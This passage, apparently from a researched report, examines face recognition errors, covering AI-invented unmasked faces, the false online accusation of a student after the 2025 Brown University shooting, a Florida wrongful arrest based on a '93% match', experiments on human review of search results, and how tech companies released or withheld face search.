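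| 1 in a million | 47.7% | 0.0005 | 1 |

If an investigator has a list of 500 people that certainly includes the masked person, the looser threshold would usually return the right face and about five wrong ones, which the investigator could check. Someone searching the web has no such list. Suppose they search a million faces at the stricter threshold, with a one in ten chance that the masked person is among them, and get a single match. That match has a little under a 5 percent chance of being right, about half the chance with a clear photograph.

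Senators may also be an easy test, because they are among the most photographed people in the country and an image model may have learned some of their faces in training. The model could then fill in the real jaw from memory, which it could not do for an immigration officer with few pictures online. Comparing senators with private citizens who wore the same kinds of mask could show how large this effect is.

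### The wrong people an invented face can find

Cooper and Farid measured how often an invented face fails to match the real person. They did not search a gallery of faces, so they did not measure how often it matches somebody else, which is the error that would have brought strangers to Steven Grove's Facebook page. A missed match usually harms no one, because the user gets no name.

The figures in the table's last column could be too low. Image models tend to produce typical faces, and a typical face resembles more people than an unusual one does. If this is also true of the lists of numbers that encoders produce, an invented face would get more false matches than a photograph at the same threshold. The figures could instead be too high if encoders place AI-made faces apart from real ones.

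A researcher could measure how many false leads unmasking adds, using little more than the material Cooper and Farid already had. The researcher would search for each unmasked senator in a large gallery that contains no senators, count the matches above the threshold, and repeat the search with ordinary photographs of the same senators. Every match would be a wrong person, and the difference between the two counts would be the number added by unmasking. The searches should also include several invented versions of each face, because a user who dislikes the first result can ask Grok for another, and every new face is another chance to match a stranger.

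## The Brown University shooting, 2025

On Saturday 13 December 2025 a masked gunman shot eleven students in a classroom at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, killing two. Two days later an X user put a police picture of the gunman next to a photograph of an innocent student. The same day, a Reddit user described a car that led the police to the real killer. In 2013 Reddit users had falsely accused a Brown student, Sunil Tripathi, of being one of the Boston Marathon bombers.

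### From 13 to 18 December

According to the Providence Police Department's *Providence Incident Report* (2026), the Barus and Holley engineering building had only two exterior cameras, and no camera covered the classroom. Detectives used other footage to trace the gunman's route, including a recording from a university shuttle bus that passed as he walked away at 4:03 p.m. O'Brien (2025) writes in *How the ‘Reddit Detective Agency’ and surveillance technology helped find the suspect* that the gunman's medical-type mask kept face recognition software from identifying him.

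The authorities made the first misidentification. Early on Sunday they announced that they were holding a "person of interest" and lifted the order to stay indoors. Late that night the mayor, Brett Smiley, acknowledged that the authorities had the wrong man, according to Ocean State Media's *Brown shooting suspect found dead, officials say*. Someone had already leaked the man's name to reporters, and news outlets were using it. "It's hard to put that back in the bottle," said Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, according to NewsNation's *Brown University warns against ‘harmful doxxing’ amid search for gunman*.

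| Date | Investigation | Accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 15 December | FBI publishes pictures of the gunman; a Reddit user later known as "John" posts about a car; the gunman kills a professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | An X account names the student Mustapha Kharbouch |
| Tuesday 16 December | Tip line receives a message about the Reddit post | Large accounts ask why Brown removed web pages about Kharbouch; Neronha warns against speculation |
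| Wednesday 17 December | John meets the police; a car rental record gives them a name | Influencers allege a cover-up |
| Thursday 18 December | Court issues an arrest warrant; police find Claudio Neves Valente dead in New Hampshire | The case against Kharbouch collapses |

### How Kharbouch was singled out

Kharbouch, a Palestinian, was studying international affairs and anthropology at Brown. *Brown University shooting* (Cercone, 2025) reports that the X account @0hour1 shared his name and photograph on 15 December and set the photograph beside the police picture. The posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. Other users then falsely claimed that the police had identified him.

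Comparing faces could show very little, because a mask hid the lower half of the gunman's face. Alex Jones, the host of the conspiracy programme Infowars, nevertheless spoke of a "dead ringer" for the shooter, according to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. The gunman was a 48-year-old who had studied physics at Brown for two semesters and left in 2001. Anyone who looked for him among current students was therefore doing an absent-target search by hand, in which even the closest match would be innocent.

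Some accounts also said that Kharbouch's gait matched. Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* describes the evidence as amateur analysis of his walk at a pro-Palestinian protest. This was even weaker than the comparison Blaze News had retracted earlier that month, which included measurements.

The police also used gait, but only to link clips to one another. Detectives noted a distinctive walk, "with foot movements," in the footage from 13 December and took it as a sign that the clips showed one man. They relied on experience and gave no measurements, so they could have been wrong. A mistake would have put a stranger's clip into the sequence, but it would not have named anyone.

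Kharbouch's identity and politics probably explain better than resemblance why users picked him out of thousands of students. Axios found that popular right-wing accounts treated his being Palestinian, openly queer and outspoken on Gaza as suspicious in itself. One of the two students killed was vice president of the college Republican club, and people who already suspected that the attack was political had a reason to prefer a suspect with Kharbouch's views. His lawyers, in Muslim Advocates' *Mustapha Kharbouch Responds to Anti-Palestinian Online Smear Campaign* (2025), say that bad-faith actors blamed him merely for being Palestinian.

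### The missing web pages

Brown had removed several pages that mentioned Kharbouch, including a profile with a photograph of him in a keffiyeh, a Palestinian scarf. End Wokeness, an X account with nearly 4 million followers, asked why the university had scrubbed him from its website. The influencers Benny Johnson and Laura Loomer, who also have millions of followers, raised the same question. Harmeet Dhillon, a senior official at the US Justice Department, also amplified claims that the removal was suspicious.

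Neronha answered at a press conference on the Tuesday evening that "there are lots of reasons why a page might be taken down." He added that if the name had meant anything to the investigation, the police would have been looking for that person. Brown's president, Christina Paxson, said there that she knew nothing about the removal, which probably didn't reassure people who suspected a cover-up. A university spokesman said it was not unusual to protect people in this way when strangers were publishing their private details. Kharbouch's lawyers said Brown took the pages down as a precaution after the accusations began.

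If the lawyers are right, the accusers caused the profile's removal and then cited it as evidence. Some users had misread the disappearance of the Tripathi family's Facebook page in the same way. Axios reports that the profile disappeared before the accusations, and Cercone could not establish when it was removed. But the X account had shared Kharbouch's name by Monday, and Neronha was asked about the website on Tuesday, which fits the lawyers' version better. Even an earlier removal would have had many innocent explanations.

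Jack Posobiec, a conservative pundit, claimed that a source had told him Providence police were looking into Kharbouch. Kharbouch's lawyers confirm that the authorities asked where he had been on the day of the shooting, but don't say why. If the posts prompted the question, the police interest was as circular as the FBI's interest in Kerkhoff, and by the lawyers' account it probably took time away from real leads.

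### Threats, and few corrections

Kharbouch woke on the Tuesday to find the accusations online and then received what he called "non-stop death threats and hate speech." On her show on 17 December, Loomer alleged a massive cover-up of his identity but said she was not saying he was the shooter. Shaun Maguire, a prominent venture capitalist, called him "very likely" the killer.

Few people issued corrections after Neves Valente was named. End Wokeness's question about the website has since disappeared from X. Loomer continued to claim that the shooter was a Muslim. On 19 December @0hour1 wrote to Kharbouch, "I never said it was you," said that Kharbouch had fitted the description "based on YouTube videos," and wished him good luck in his life. Cercone found that other prominent accounts also conceded the point without much apology. As of early December 2026, no news outlet seems to have reported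 a lawsuit by Kharbouch.

### What John had seen

The police know John's full identity but have published only his first name. According to a review by the consulting firm Teneo, described in The Brown Daily Herald's *External review finds Dec. 13 shooting likely could not have been prevented* (2026), he is a Brown graduate who often trespassed in the Barus and Holley building. In a bathroom there on the afternoon of the shooting, he met a man whose clothes seemed too light for the weather.

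John followed him outside. According to the police affidavit for the arrest warrant, as reported by WBUR (2025), the man approached a grey sedan near the Rhode Island Historical Society, a few streets away, and its lights came on as if he had unlocked it. Then he turned and walked off. He kept looping back and changing direction whenever he saw John, who called it "a game of cat and mouse." John asked him why he was circling the block when his car was back there, and the man asked why John was harassing him. They stood about two feet apart. A camera recorded the two of them at about 2:16 p.m., less than two hours before the shooting.

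On Monday the FBI released its pictures, and they soon appeared on r/Providence, Reddit's forum for the city. John recognised the man and wrote there that the police should "look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates, possibly a rental." He described where the car had been parked and how the man had unlocked and relocked it, and said he had walked up to it himself and seen the plates.

Others may also have noticed something odd. Santucci writes in *How a Reddit post about the Brown shooter* that a Brown faculty member reported seeing the car move unusually slowly near the campus two days before the shooting. The Teneo review also mentions an alleged encounter between Neves Valente and a custodian, but found no evidence that anyone had reported it to a supervisor or the campus police.

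### From a car to a name

Other Reddit users urged John to contact the FBI, and he said he had. The police report credits someone else, an anonymous source who told the tip line about the post on 16 December. Ocean State Media's *How a Reddit post unlocked the investigation into the Brown University shooting* says investigators did not see it until the 17th, so the tip may have gone unread for a day. Investigators had too few ways to sort the large number of tips, according to a review by the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a consulting group that the city hired.

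The post stood out because John knew something that the police had not published. No released video showed a Nissan or a Florida plate. Large trees hid the parking place from the cameras, so even the detectives had not noticed the car. They went back through their footage and found a grey or blue Nissan sedan that looked like a Sentra. The post also explained their video of the encounter.

On 17 December the police published pictures of John and asked for help finding him. He walked up to officers that evening and gave a recorded interview. When they showed him pictures of the car, he said it might be the one.

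Providence has dozens of cameras that read number plates and record a car's make and colour. They had recorded the Nissan 14 times since 1 December, but until John's post nobody knew which car to look for. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) reports PERF's finding that the cameras let detectives narrow thousands of possible vehicles to two. One picture showed part of a Florida plate, and the rest came from the records of the Alamo rental office in Boston. A man with a Florida driving licence in the name of Claudio Manuel Neves Valente had rented the car on 1 December.

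The detectives compared the renter's appearance with the gunman's only after they had his name. Alamo's video from 17 November showed him in the same two-tone jacket, dark trousers and glasses as the gunman. In the video from 1 December he wore a bright blue shirt with a logo that matched one visible under the gunman's jacket. Brown's records showed that he had been a student there, and his 2017 visa listed Barus and Holley as the university's address. He had also studied in Portugal for five years alongside Nuno Loureiro, the MIT professor killed on the Monday.

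The police soon stopped relying on these likenesses. They planned to detain Neves Valente and take a DNA sample when he returned the car, but he didn't appear. A credit card payment led them to a storage facility in Salem, New Hampshire, where they found the Nissan outside and his body in an empty unit. His DNA matched traces on ballistic evidence from the classroom, and one of the guns near him matched the shell casings.

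### Resemblance and first-hand observation

Kharbouch's accusers relied on a photograph, protest footage and a missing web page. None of the main posts came from someone who claimed to have seen him near the building that afternoon. Because the material was public, users could have made much the same case against a different student.

John also relied on a resemblance when he decided that the man in the FBI's pictures was the one he had met. But he was recognising someone he had stood next to two days earlier, who was wearing the same clothes, whereas @0hour1 was comparing two photographs. His judgment was also easy to test, because if he had mixed up two strangers, the camera near the Historical Society would have shown him arguing with someone other than the police's suspect.

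John did not see the shooting, so he could not say whether the man in the street footage was the gunman. On 15 December detectives showed stills of the man to three wounded students, and all three identified him as the shooter. Showing a witness pictures of only one person can prompt the witness to identify that person, so their identification was weaker evidence than the DNA match that later confirmed it.

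The people who repeated the accusation against Kharbouch checked it against each other's posts rather than putting it through such tests. The officials who could compare it with the evidence dismissed it on Tuesday, but it continued to spread.

John's method is still open to objection because, like the users who accused Kharbouch, he published his suspicion to strangers before the police had acted on it. He could have sent it to the FBI alone. Florida plates are common on rental cars, so the driver of another grey Nissan might have found a crowd around it. At least one unconnected car probably fitted the description closely, because the detectives' own search ended with two possible vehicles. Neves Valente could also have read the post and fled or got rid of the car, though no one has reported that he did.

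An innocent driver would have been in some danger, but less than Kharbouch was. John gave no name, face or plate number. The police needed the camera network and Alamo's records to trace the driver from his description, and Reddit users had neither. If a tourist had rented the Nissan, the detectives would probably have seen the wrong man in Alamo's video and moved on, and the tourist might never have known. But Kharbouch's name and face were in the first posts, so any reader could act on them at once.

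Publishing the post also helped. A reader passed it to the tip line, and the Associated Press contacted John about it on the Tuesday, while his own message to the FBI was one of a great many. A private tip, combined with a better system for sorting tips, would have been safer, and PERF recommended such a system.

Where people posted also made a difference. O'Brien found that harmful accusations were largely absent from r/Providence, whose chief moderator remembered the Boston case and said the forum was wary of witch hunts. On X, several of the people who spread the accusation had millions of followers and no moderator to answer to. But neither the subreddit's restraint nor a private tip line would have protected the man the police detained on the first weekend, because his name leaked from the official investigation.

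## Police face searches and the people who check the results

The police in Providence detained the wrong man even though they had detectives, witnesses and legal powers that Reddit users lacked. Police who run face searches have the same advantages, and many also have written rules on how far to trust a match. Their mistakes therefore show how much a human check protects people when the checkers have been warned. In a well-documented Florida case, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child in a city Dillon says he had never visited.

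Dillon sued in June 2026 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The fullest account of the case is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side.

### From a phone picture to a "93% match"

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 whether she wanted to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next day an officer watched the restaurant's security footage and photographed the computer screen with his phone. The man's face in the photos is blurred, turned to one side and partly in shadow. The ACLU believes the police used these photos for the face search, although the police could have copied the video itself.

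The lead officer searched booking photographs and the county's sex offender register without success, then sent the pictures to neighbouring police forces. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run the pictures through a face recognition program. The lead officer's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the ACLU, the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored, and did not warn that the result was only a lead.

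The 93 percent is a similarity score, like the 94 percent in the gait comparison used to name Shauni Kerkhoff. The sheriff's office had access to a state-wide gallery that held more than 38.5 million pictures in 2022, including mugshots and driving licence photographs. A leading encoder makes about one false match in 160 million comparisons of good portraits. If the sergeant searched the state-wide gallery and the man in the restaurant was not in it, a search at that rate would have about a one in five chance of returning an innocent person. At one false match in a million, which is plausible for a picture of a screen, it would return nearly 40 innocent people.

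The lead officer phoned Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, the same afternoon. Dillon remembers the officer saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer could have checked the footage for the scar, but the ACLU says he never did and left the call out of his file. When Dillon phoned the police in both cities to ask about the call, they told him it sounded like a hoax.

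On 10 January 2024, 69 days after the incident, another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. Nobody showed them to the girl. The manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100 percent sure. She had been too busy to follow what the man said to the girl, but she had told the police that he was a regular customer. Having seen the man several times made her a better witness than most, but his being a regular was also strong evidence against her choice, because Dillon lived about five hours away.

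Two days later an analyst reported that automatic plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. Dillon could have come in another car, but the report was consistent with everything he had said. The police also had better leads. The man in the footage had collected food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably ordered by phone, and McDonald's might have had his name or payment details. He was a regular, so he probably also appeared in older footage, perhaps more clearly. The ACLU believes that the police pursued neither lead.

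The file then shows no activity until 31 July 2024, when the lead officer applied for an arrest warrant. He cited the 93 percent match and the manager's choice. He left out the plate readers, Dillon's denial, the distance, the poor pictures and the manager's remark that the man was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

The deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) includes body-camera video of the arrest. Dillon spent the night in custody. To get out, he paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. He lost about a month's work in his most profitable season, and his mugshot stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened. He told his lawyers that he now avoids talking to children in public.

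### Six people checked the match

Six people or offices had a chance to stop the mistake.

| Who | What they did | What they had to go on besides the face match |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's sergeant | Passed on Dillon's name | Apparently nothing |
| Lead officer | Compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage | The distance, the denial, the scar, the plate readers, the manager's remark |
| Restaurant manager | Picked Dillon from six photographs | Her memory of the man |
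| Prosecutors | Received the warrant request | What the lead officer wrote |
| Judge | Signed the warrant | What the lead officer wrote |
| Arresting deputy | Made the arrest | The warrant |

Only the lead officer knew enough to clear Dillon, and he had said he was convinced on the day the match arrived. The others mostly relied on someone earlier in the list. Dillon's wife told the deputy that her husband had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and the deputy answered that it was not his investigation. The Jacksonville Beach police later said that issuing a warrant was solely the prosecutors' decision.

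Since 2022, the department had had a written rule that face search results are "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own decision about identity, but the rule did not explain how. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a photo lineup satisfied it. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search, has said he would probably kick an officer out of his office for treating a face match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. The lead officer had a witness as well as a match, so he had nominally met Waters's standard.

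The manager's identification added much less evidence than it seemed to. Police build a photo lineup by placing the suspect's picture among fillers, which are pictures of people who resemble the suspect but are known to be innocent. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the restaurant, while the fillers only had to resemble Dillon. Of the six people in the lineup, he was therefore likely to look most like the man the manager remembered, whether or not he had been there.

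How the police found a suspect affects how much a witness's identification proves, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a suspect has a 10 percent chance of being guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If the police found the suspect through a tip about a car, the witness might mistakenly pick an innocent suspect 5 percent of the time, so a pick raises the chance of guilt to 57 percent. If they found him through a face search, an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, and the witness might mistakenly pick him 40 percent of the time. A pick then raises the chance of guilt to only 14 percent.

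Dillon is asking for damages and changes in police policy, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026). His lawyers say that a face search with the software also led a different Florida deputy to identify him as a suspect after an altercation at a bar in April 2023.

### Fifteen known arrests

By July 2026 the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known cases in which US police wrongly arrested someone after a false face match. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the lookalike from a lineup.

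The same sheriff's office made another of these arrests after a false match in a car theft investigation led it to Jalil Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina. A photo lineup again seemed to confirm the match. The authorities brought him to Jacksonville and held him for nearly three months. Prosecutors dropped all the charges in May 2026.

Officers arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 at the request of the police in Fargo, North Dakota. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Louisiana, where he had never been. Distance from the crime is the most common evidence against the match in these cases. A large gallery makes distant matches likely because the closest lookalike can live anywhere the gallery covers, whereas a witness or a neighbour would normally suggest somebody local. Investigators could use distance as a quick test and ask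 what else connects a candidate to the place before they show anyone a photograph.

Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 although he had a verifiable alibi. In his case an officer, not a witness, compared the faces and confirmed the match.

The total of 15 is probably too low, because such cases can take years to come out. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis in August 2021 became public in January 2025. Officers arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, for the Maryland police in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail sooner might never be counted. Other cases remain disputed. Detectives in Jacksonville arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale in 2015 after a face search that gave a low confidence score. Lynch said the match was false, but he could not get enough evidence about the search before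 trial to challenge it.

No one can calculate an error rate from the 15 either, because that would require the number of searches and the number of correct arrests that followed them.

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests. The city now forbids arrests based only on a face search followed by a lineup, and so does Indiana. At least twenty jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition altogether.

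### How well people judge a candidate list

Experiments show that even careful people struggle to check the results of face searches, so carelessness alone may not explain Dillon's case. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, using results from the system that Australian passport officers used to catch people applying under a false name. The researchers ran photographs of applicants against more than a million passport pictures and kept the eight faces that the software ranked highest for each. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier picture of the applicant. The other half simulated searches in which the person being sought does not appear.

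In the first experiment, 36 students had to find the applicant in each list or say that the applicant was not there. They were right 45 percent of the time for adults, 41 percent for adolescents and 39 percent for children. Always answering that the applicant was not there would have been right 50 percent of the time.

The second experiment compared three groups, with 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
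|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 lists a day in their normal work and had been in the job for eight years on average. This practice did not help them, perhaps because officers seldom learn whether a decision was right. The accuracy of individual officers and examiners ranged from 20 to 85 percent and was not linked to length of service.

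The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often. They overlooked the right face as often as everyone else, and they were still wrong on almost a third of the lists. Avoiding wrong choices is the more useful skill for police work, since a wrong choice can put an innocent person under suspicion. But the study tested only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and White and colleagues could not tell whether it came from training or talent.

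Detectives have more than 18 seconds to review a list of candidates, but the students in the first experiment had no time limit and did no better, though they spent only about ten seconds on each list. In other ways the test was easier than police work, because passport photographs are sharp and face the camera. Encoders have improved a great deal since 2015, but this helps the reviewer only when the right person is in the gallery. Otherwise, a better encoder and a bigger gallery produce more convincing lookalikes for the reviewer to reject.

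### The effect of a criminal record or a colleague's verdict

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) studied what happens when a list of possible matches includes information besides faces. They took pictures of two suspects from real security footage and used Google's image search to find three lookalikes for each, all presumably innocent. They told 149 people recruited online that face recognition software had proposed the three as possible matches. Participants could always answer "none of them", which was the correct answer each time.

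In one task, 74 percent of the participants picked one of the three candidates. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. However, their choices split almost evenly among the three. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first on the page, so position may explain part of the effect on the ratings.

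In the other task, each candidate came with a random piece of biography, and 57 percent of participants picked somebody. Of the 84 people who made a choice, 43 (51 percent) picked the man described as having convictions for similar crimes, far more than the third expected by chance. Another 19 picked the man described as having served in the US Coast Guard, and 22 picked the man described as having been in prison when the crime took place.

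Psychologists call this contextual bias, meaning that irrelevant information changes the result of a comparison. The experiment can't show whether biographies influence people more than scores do, because the biography task used only Black men's faces and the score task only white men's, while most participants were white. Many participants also paid little attention. Only 14 percent made fewer than two mistakes in a six-item check on what they had just read, and this inattention might explain the votes for the prisoner. A police search can supply the same kind of hint without text, because a mugshot shows that the police have arrested the person before. Dillon recalls that the officer had his mugshot in front of him.

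Another person's opinion can also bias a comparison. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short videos of a man walking down a corridor, followed by a photograph, and asked whether it was the same man. Before some photographs, participants read a randomly chosen statement that a super-recogniser, someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had already said yes or no.

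| What participants read | Correct when the photograph showed the man | Correct when it showed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recogniser said it matched | 84% | 76% |
| No opinion | 82% | 79% |
| Super-recogniser said it did not match | 76% | 83% |

A false "match" opinion lowered accuracy by only three points compared with no opinion, a difference that could be chance. A false "no match" lowered it by about seven points, which was statistically significant. The effects are modest, but participants saw only one stranger's opinion and had nothing at stake. Those who scored higher on a standard test of face memory were no less susceptible. Only one participant qualified as a super-recogniser, so the study can't show whether super-recognisers would resist.

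### Overruling an accurate machine

Police forces often describe the human reviewer as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested this with 129 people and 78 pairs of faces. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the two faces belonged to the same person, then saw a simulated system's answer and could change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

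The system's verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, and helped most when participants had seen the faces for only two seconds. They would have reached 92.3 percent by accepting every verdict, so they must have overruled many correct ones. They also missed many of the system's errors. The system was wrong about six pairs, which gave the group 774 chances to overrule it. In 138 of these, a participant who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. People switched most readily when they had only been guessing, which is likely to be common with a poor probe image.

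Hiding the software's result would prevent such switches but would also lose the gain in accuracy. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias*, compared two ways of presenting it. Participants judged 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people, a ratio closer to that of passport checks. One group of 54 saw the software's similarity score on a scale where 0.5 was the threshold, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch." The software was right about every pair, and participants knew that it had been over 99.9 percent accurate in earlier tests. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but nobody in either group got every pair right.

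The group that saw only the verdict was more inclined to answer "match," so it accepted more pairs that showed different people, which is the error that leads to a wrongful arrest. Participants who saw the scores knew the threshold, so they were able to treat a result near it with more caution. The Jacksonville Beach officer had a number, but apparently no threshold or other scores to compare it with.

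### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that search tools should hide scores and biographical details, shuffle the candidates, and add people known to be innocent, and that a second reviewer should check the result without knowing whom the first one chose. They did not test any of these changes, but other studies give some idea of how each would work.

The case for hiding criminal records is the clearest, because a record had a large effect on people's choices but is not evidence of whether two faces match. Investigators can look it up after writing down their decision.

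The evidence on scores is mixed. A random score did not change people's choices in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, and a real one made people more cautious in Mueller's. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, tested scores on longer lists of 50 faces, the number the Italian police system always returns. Their 180 untrained participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list. They did this for ten lists, five of which did not contain the face. Some participants saw similarity percentages, some saw none, and some were told to ignore the percentages they saw. Overall, the percentages made no significant difference.

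Telling participants to ignore the percentages may have backfired. Among participants who saw the faces one at a time, those without percentages picked a wrong person from 24 percent of the lists that did not contain the target. The figure was 44 percent for those shown percentages and 52 percent for those also told to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people and the overall pattern fell just short of statistical significance, so this may be due to chance. Even so, the result does not support the cheapest remedy, a warning on the screen.

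A better compromise is to show the score late. The reviewer first compares the faces and records a decision, then sees the score and can change the decision, and both versions stay on file. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this procedure, a form of what forensic scientists call linear sequential unmasking. Hua and colleagues point to earlier research in which combining separate human and machine judgments by a formula beat either alone. That method also requires the human to judge before seeing the score. The score should appear with the threshold and the number of strangers in the gallery expected to score as high. An officer who read "93%, and about 40 innocent people would score this high" would have had less reason to be convinced.

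Shuffling addresses the bias toward the first result on the list. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly randomised the order of fingerprint search results before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Shuffling would spread such mistakes across the list but would not necessarily reduce their number. White and colleagues shuffled all their lists and showed only the faces, and most participants still got more than half of the lists wrong.

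Showing the candidates one at a time, as Stewart and Kukucka also suggest, may lead to more wrong picks. The idea comes from research on eyewitnesses, who tend to pick the best likeness when they see everyone together. But Naser and colleagues found that when the target was not on the list, participants made wrong picks 28 percent of the time if they saw many faces at once and 40 percent if they saw them one at a time. That experiment is closer to a police search than an eyewitness lineup is, though its participants first had to memorise the face, and many of the faces were AI-generated.

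### Known-innocent faces and a second reviewer

A candidate list normally contains only suspects, so every choice looks like a success. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding fillers, similar-looking people who had died before the crime. Fillers could catch errors that shuffling only shifts to other candidates. Suppose the software adds three fillers to a list of three innocent candidates, and reviewers pick somebody 74 percent of the time, as in the score experiment, without preferring either kind of face. Half of the picks would then be fillers, so the share of lists that incriminate a living innocent person would fall from 74 to 37 percent. Police would also learn from each pick of a filler that the reviewer or the probe image is unreliable.

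Software could also choose these fillers for their similarity to the probe image. This would avoid the flaw in Dillon's lineup, where the fillers only had to resemble Dillon. The closest face among some thousands of dead people would still usually be less similar to the probe than the closest among 38 million others, so the police would need a large pool of fillers to make the comparison fair.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If two reviewers each picked somebody 74 percent of the time, choosing independently and evenly among three innocent candidates, they would agree on the same wrong person in about 18 percent of cases. If they always made the same choice, they would agree in 74 percent. Mueller and colleagues' data suggest that real reviewers would agree on the wrong person noticeably more often than 18 percent of the time. Two separate groups' average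 ratings of the 16 pairs of different people had a correlation of 0.88, so both groups tended to be misled by the same pairs. Averages over more than 50 people agree more closely than two individuals would, but two reviewers are still likely to be misled by some of the same lookalikes.

The second reviewer should also not know the first one's choice, given the effect another person's verdict had in Curley's experiment. The ACLU believes nobody reviewed the search in Dillon's case before the sergeant sent his name. A blind review might have stopped the misidentification at that point, though a reviewer who saw only the two faces could have been misled by the same resemblance. The facts that cleared Dillon concerned where he lived and where his car had been, which comparing faces could not have revealed.

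### Private deliberation among volunteers

Volunteers could adopt some of these safeguards too. *SleuthTalk* (Yuan, Mohanty and Luther, 2026) describes a tool for identifying people in American Civil War portraits. It extends Civil War Photo Sleuth, a free website that compares a portrait with more than 60,000 others and returns similar faces. Users normally publish their identifications publicly on the site. In SleuthTalk, a user instead makes a shortlist and invites up to nine people to a private workspace. The software shuffles the shortlist, and members compare features such as ears and jawlines, record how sure they are about each candidate and then vote. The user who started the project can publish an identification only if at least half the members have voted and one answer has a clear majority.

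Six experienced enthusiasts tried the tool in nine projects. Eight of the 37 candidates they shortlisted came from outside the software's first five results, so they were not simply accepting its top results. Participants said the tool made them more confident and the discussion more focused than on Facebook, where one had received abusive messages. They had not published any names by the end of the study.

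Yuan and colleagues measured confidence and behaviour but not accuracy, so nobody knows whether the groups were right more often than a person working alone. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, since the manager who was 100 percent sure about Dillon was wrong. Facebook was also better at producing names, and half of the participants received possible identifications there. A fair test would use portraits whose sitters historians have already identified, leave some of those sitters out of the database, and count the wrong names that each method produced.

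The voting can also make a private group's doubt look like agreement. In one project, a candidate received six "not sure" judgments. When the group then had to vote for the best match, four of the six members chose him, which was enough for the software to offer publication. The person who had started the project declined and left the portrait unnamed.

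## Vision models that can identify people: what has been released and withheld

Police face search systems and PimEyes run on computers that an operator controls, so the operator could in principle stop a search. Developers of other tools have had to choose whether to keep them private, offer them but block them from naming people, or publish the model for anyone to download. The largest companies have mostly withheld face search, while research groups have published the encoders that make it possible.

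### Google, Facebook and OpenAI

Google's decision to withhold face search is the oldest. The journalist Kashmir Hill told Allyn that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2011 that it was the only technology the company had developed and then held back. Schmidt thought it was too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's.

Facebook offered face recognition for years, mainly to suggest names for the people in users' photographs. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut down the system and delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing growing public concern and a lack of clear rules from regulators. It also had a financial reason, since in February a judge had approved a $650 million settlement of a suit under the Illinois biometric law. Facebook deleted the face data but kept DeepFace, the model that encoded the faces, and did not rule out using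 face recognition in later products.

In 2023, OpenAI let GPT-4 users submit pictures. The model could already recognise some well-known people, so there was no separate search tool to withhold. OpenAI trained the model to decline when a user asked who was in a photograph, mainly for privacy reasons, and reported that the model did so more than 98 percent of the time in internal tests. The rule also applied to blind people, who had been testing the feature to get descriptions of their surroundings.

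These decisions did not stop anyone determined to identify a stranger. PimEyes and Clearview AI were already selling face search before Facebook closed its system. Allyn reported in 2023 that most observers of Silicon Valley expected the large companies to eventually follow the small ones into face search, as they had followed OpenAI into chatbots.

### PIGEON and the location of a photograph

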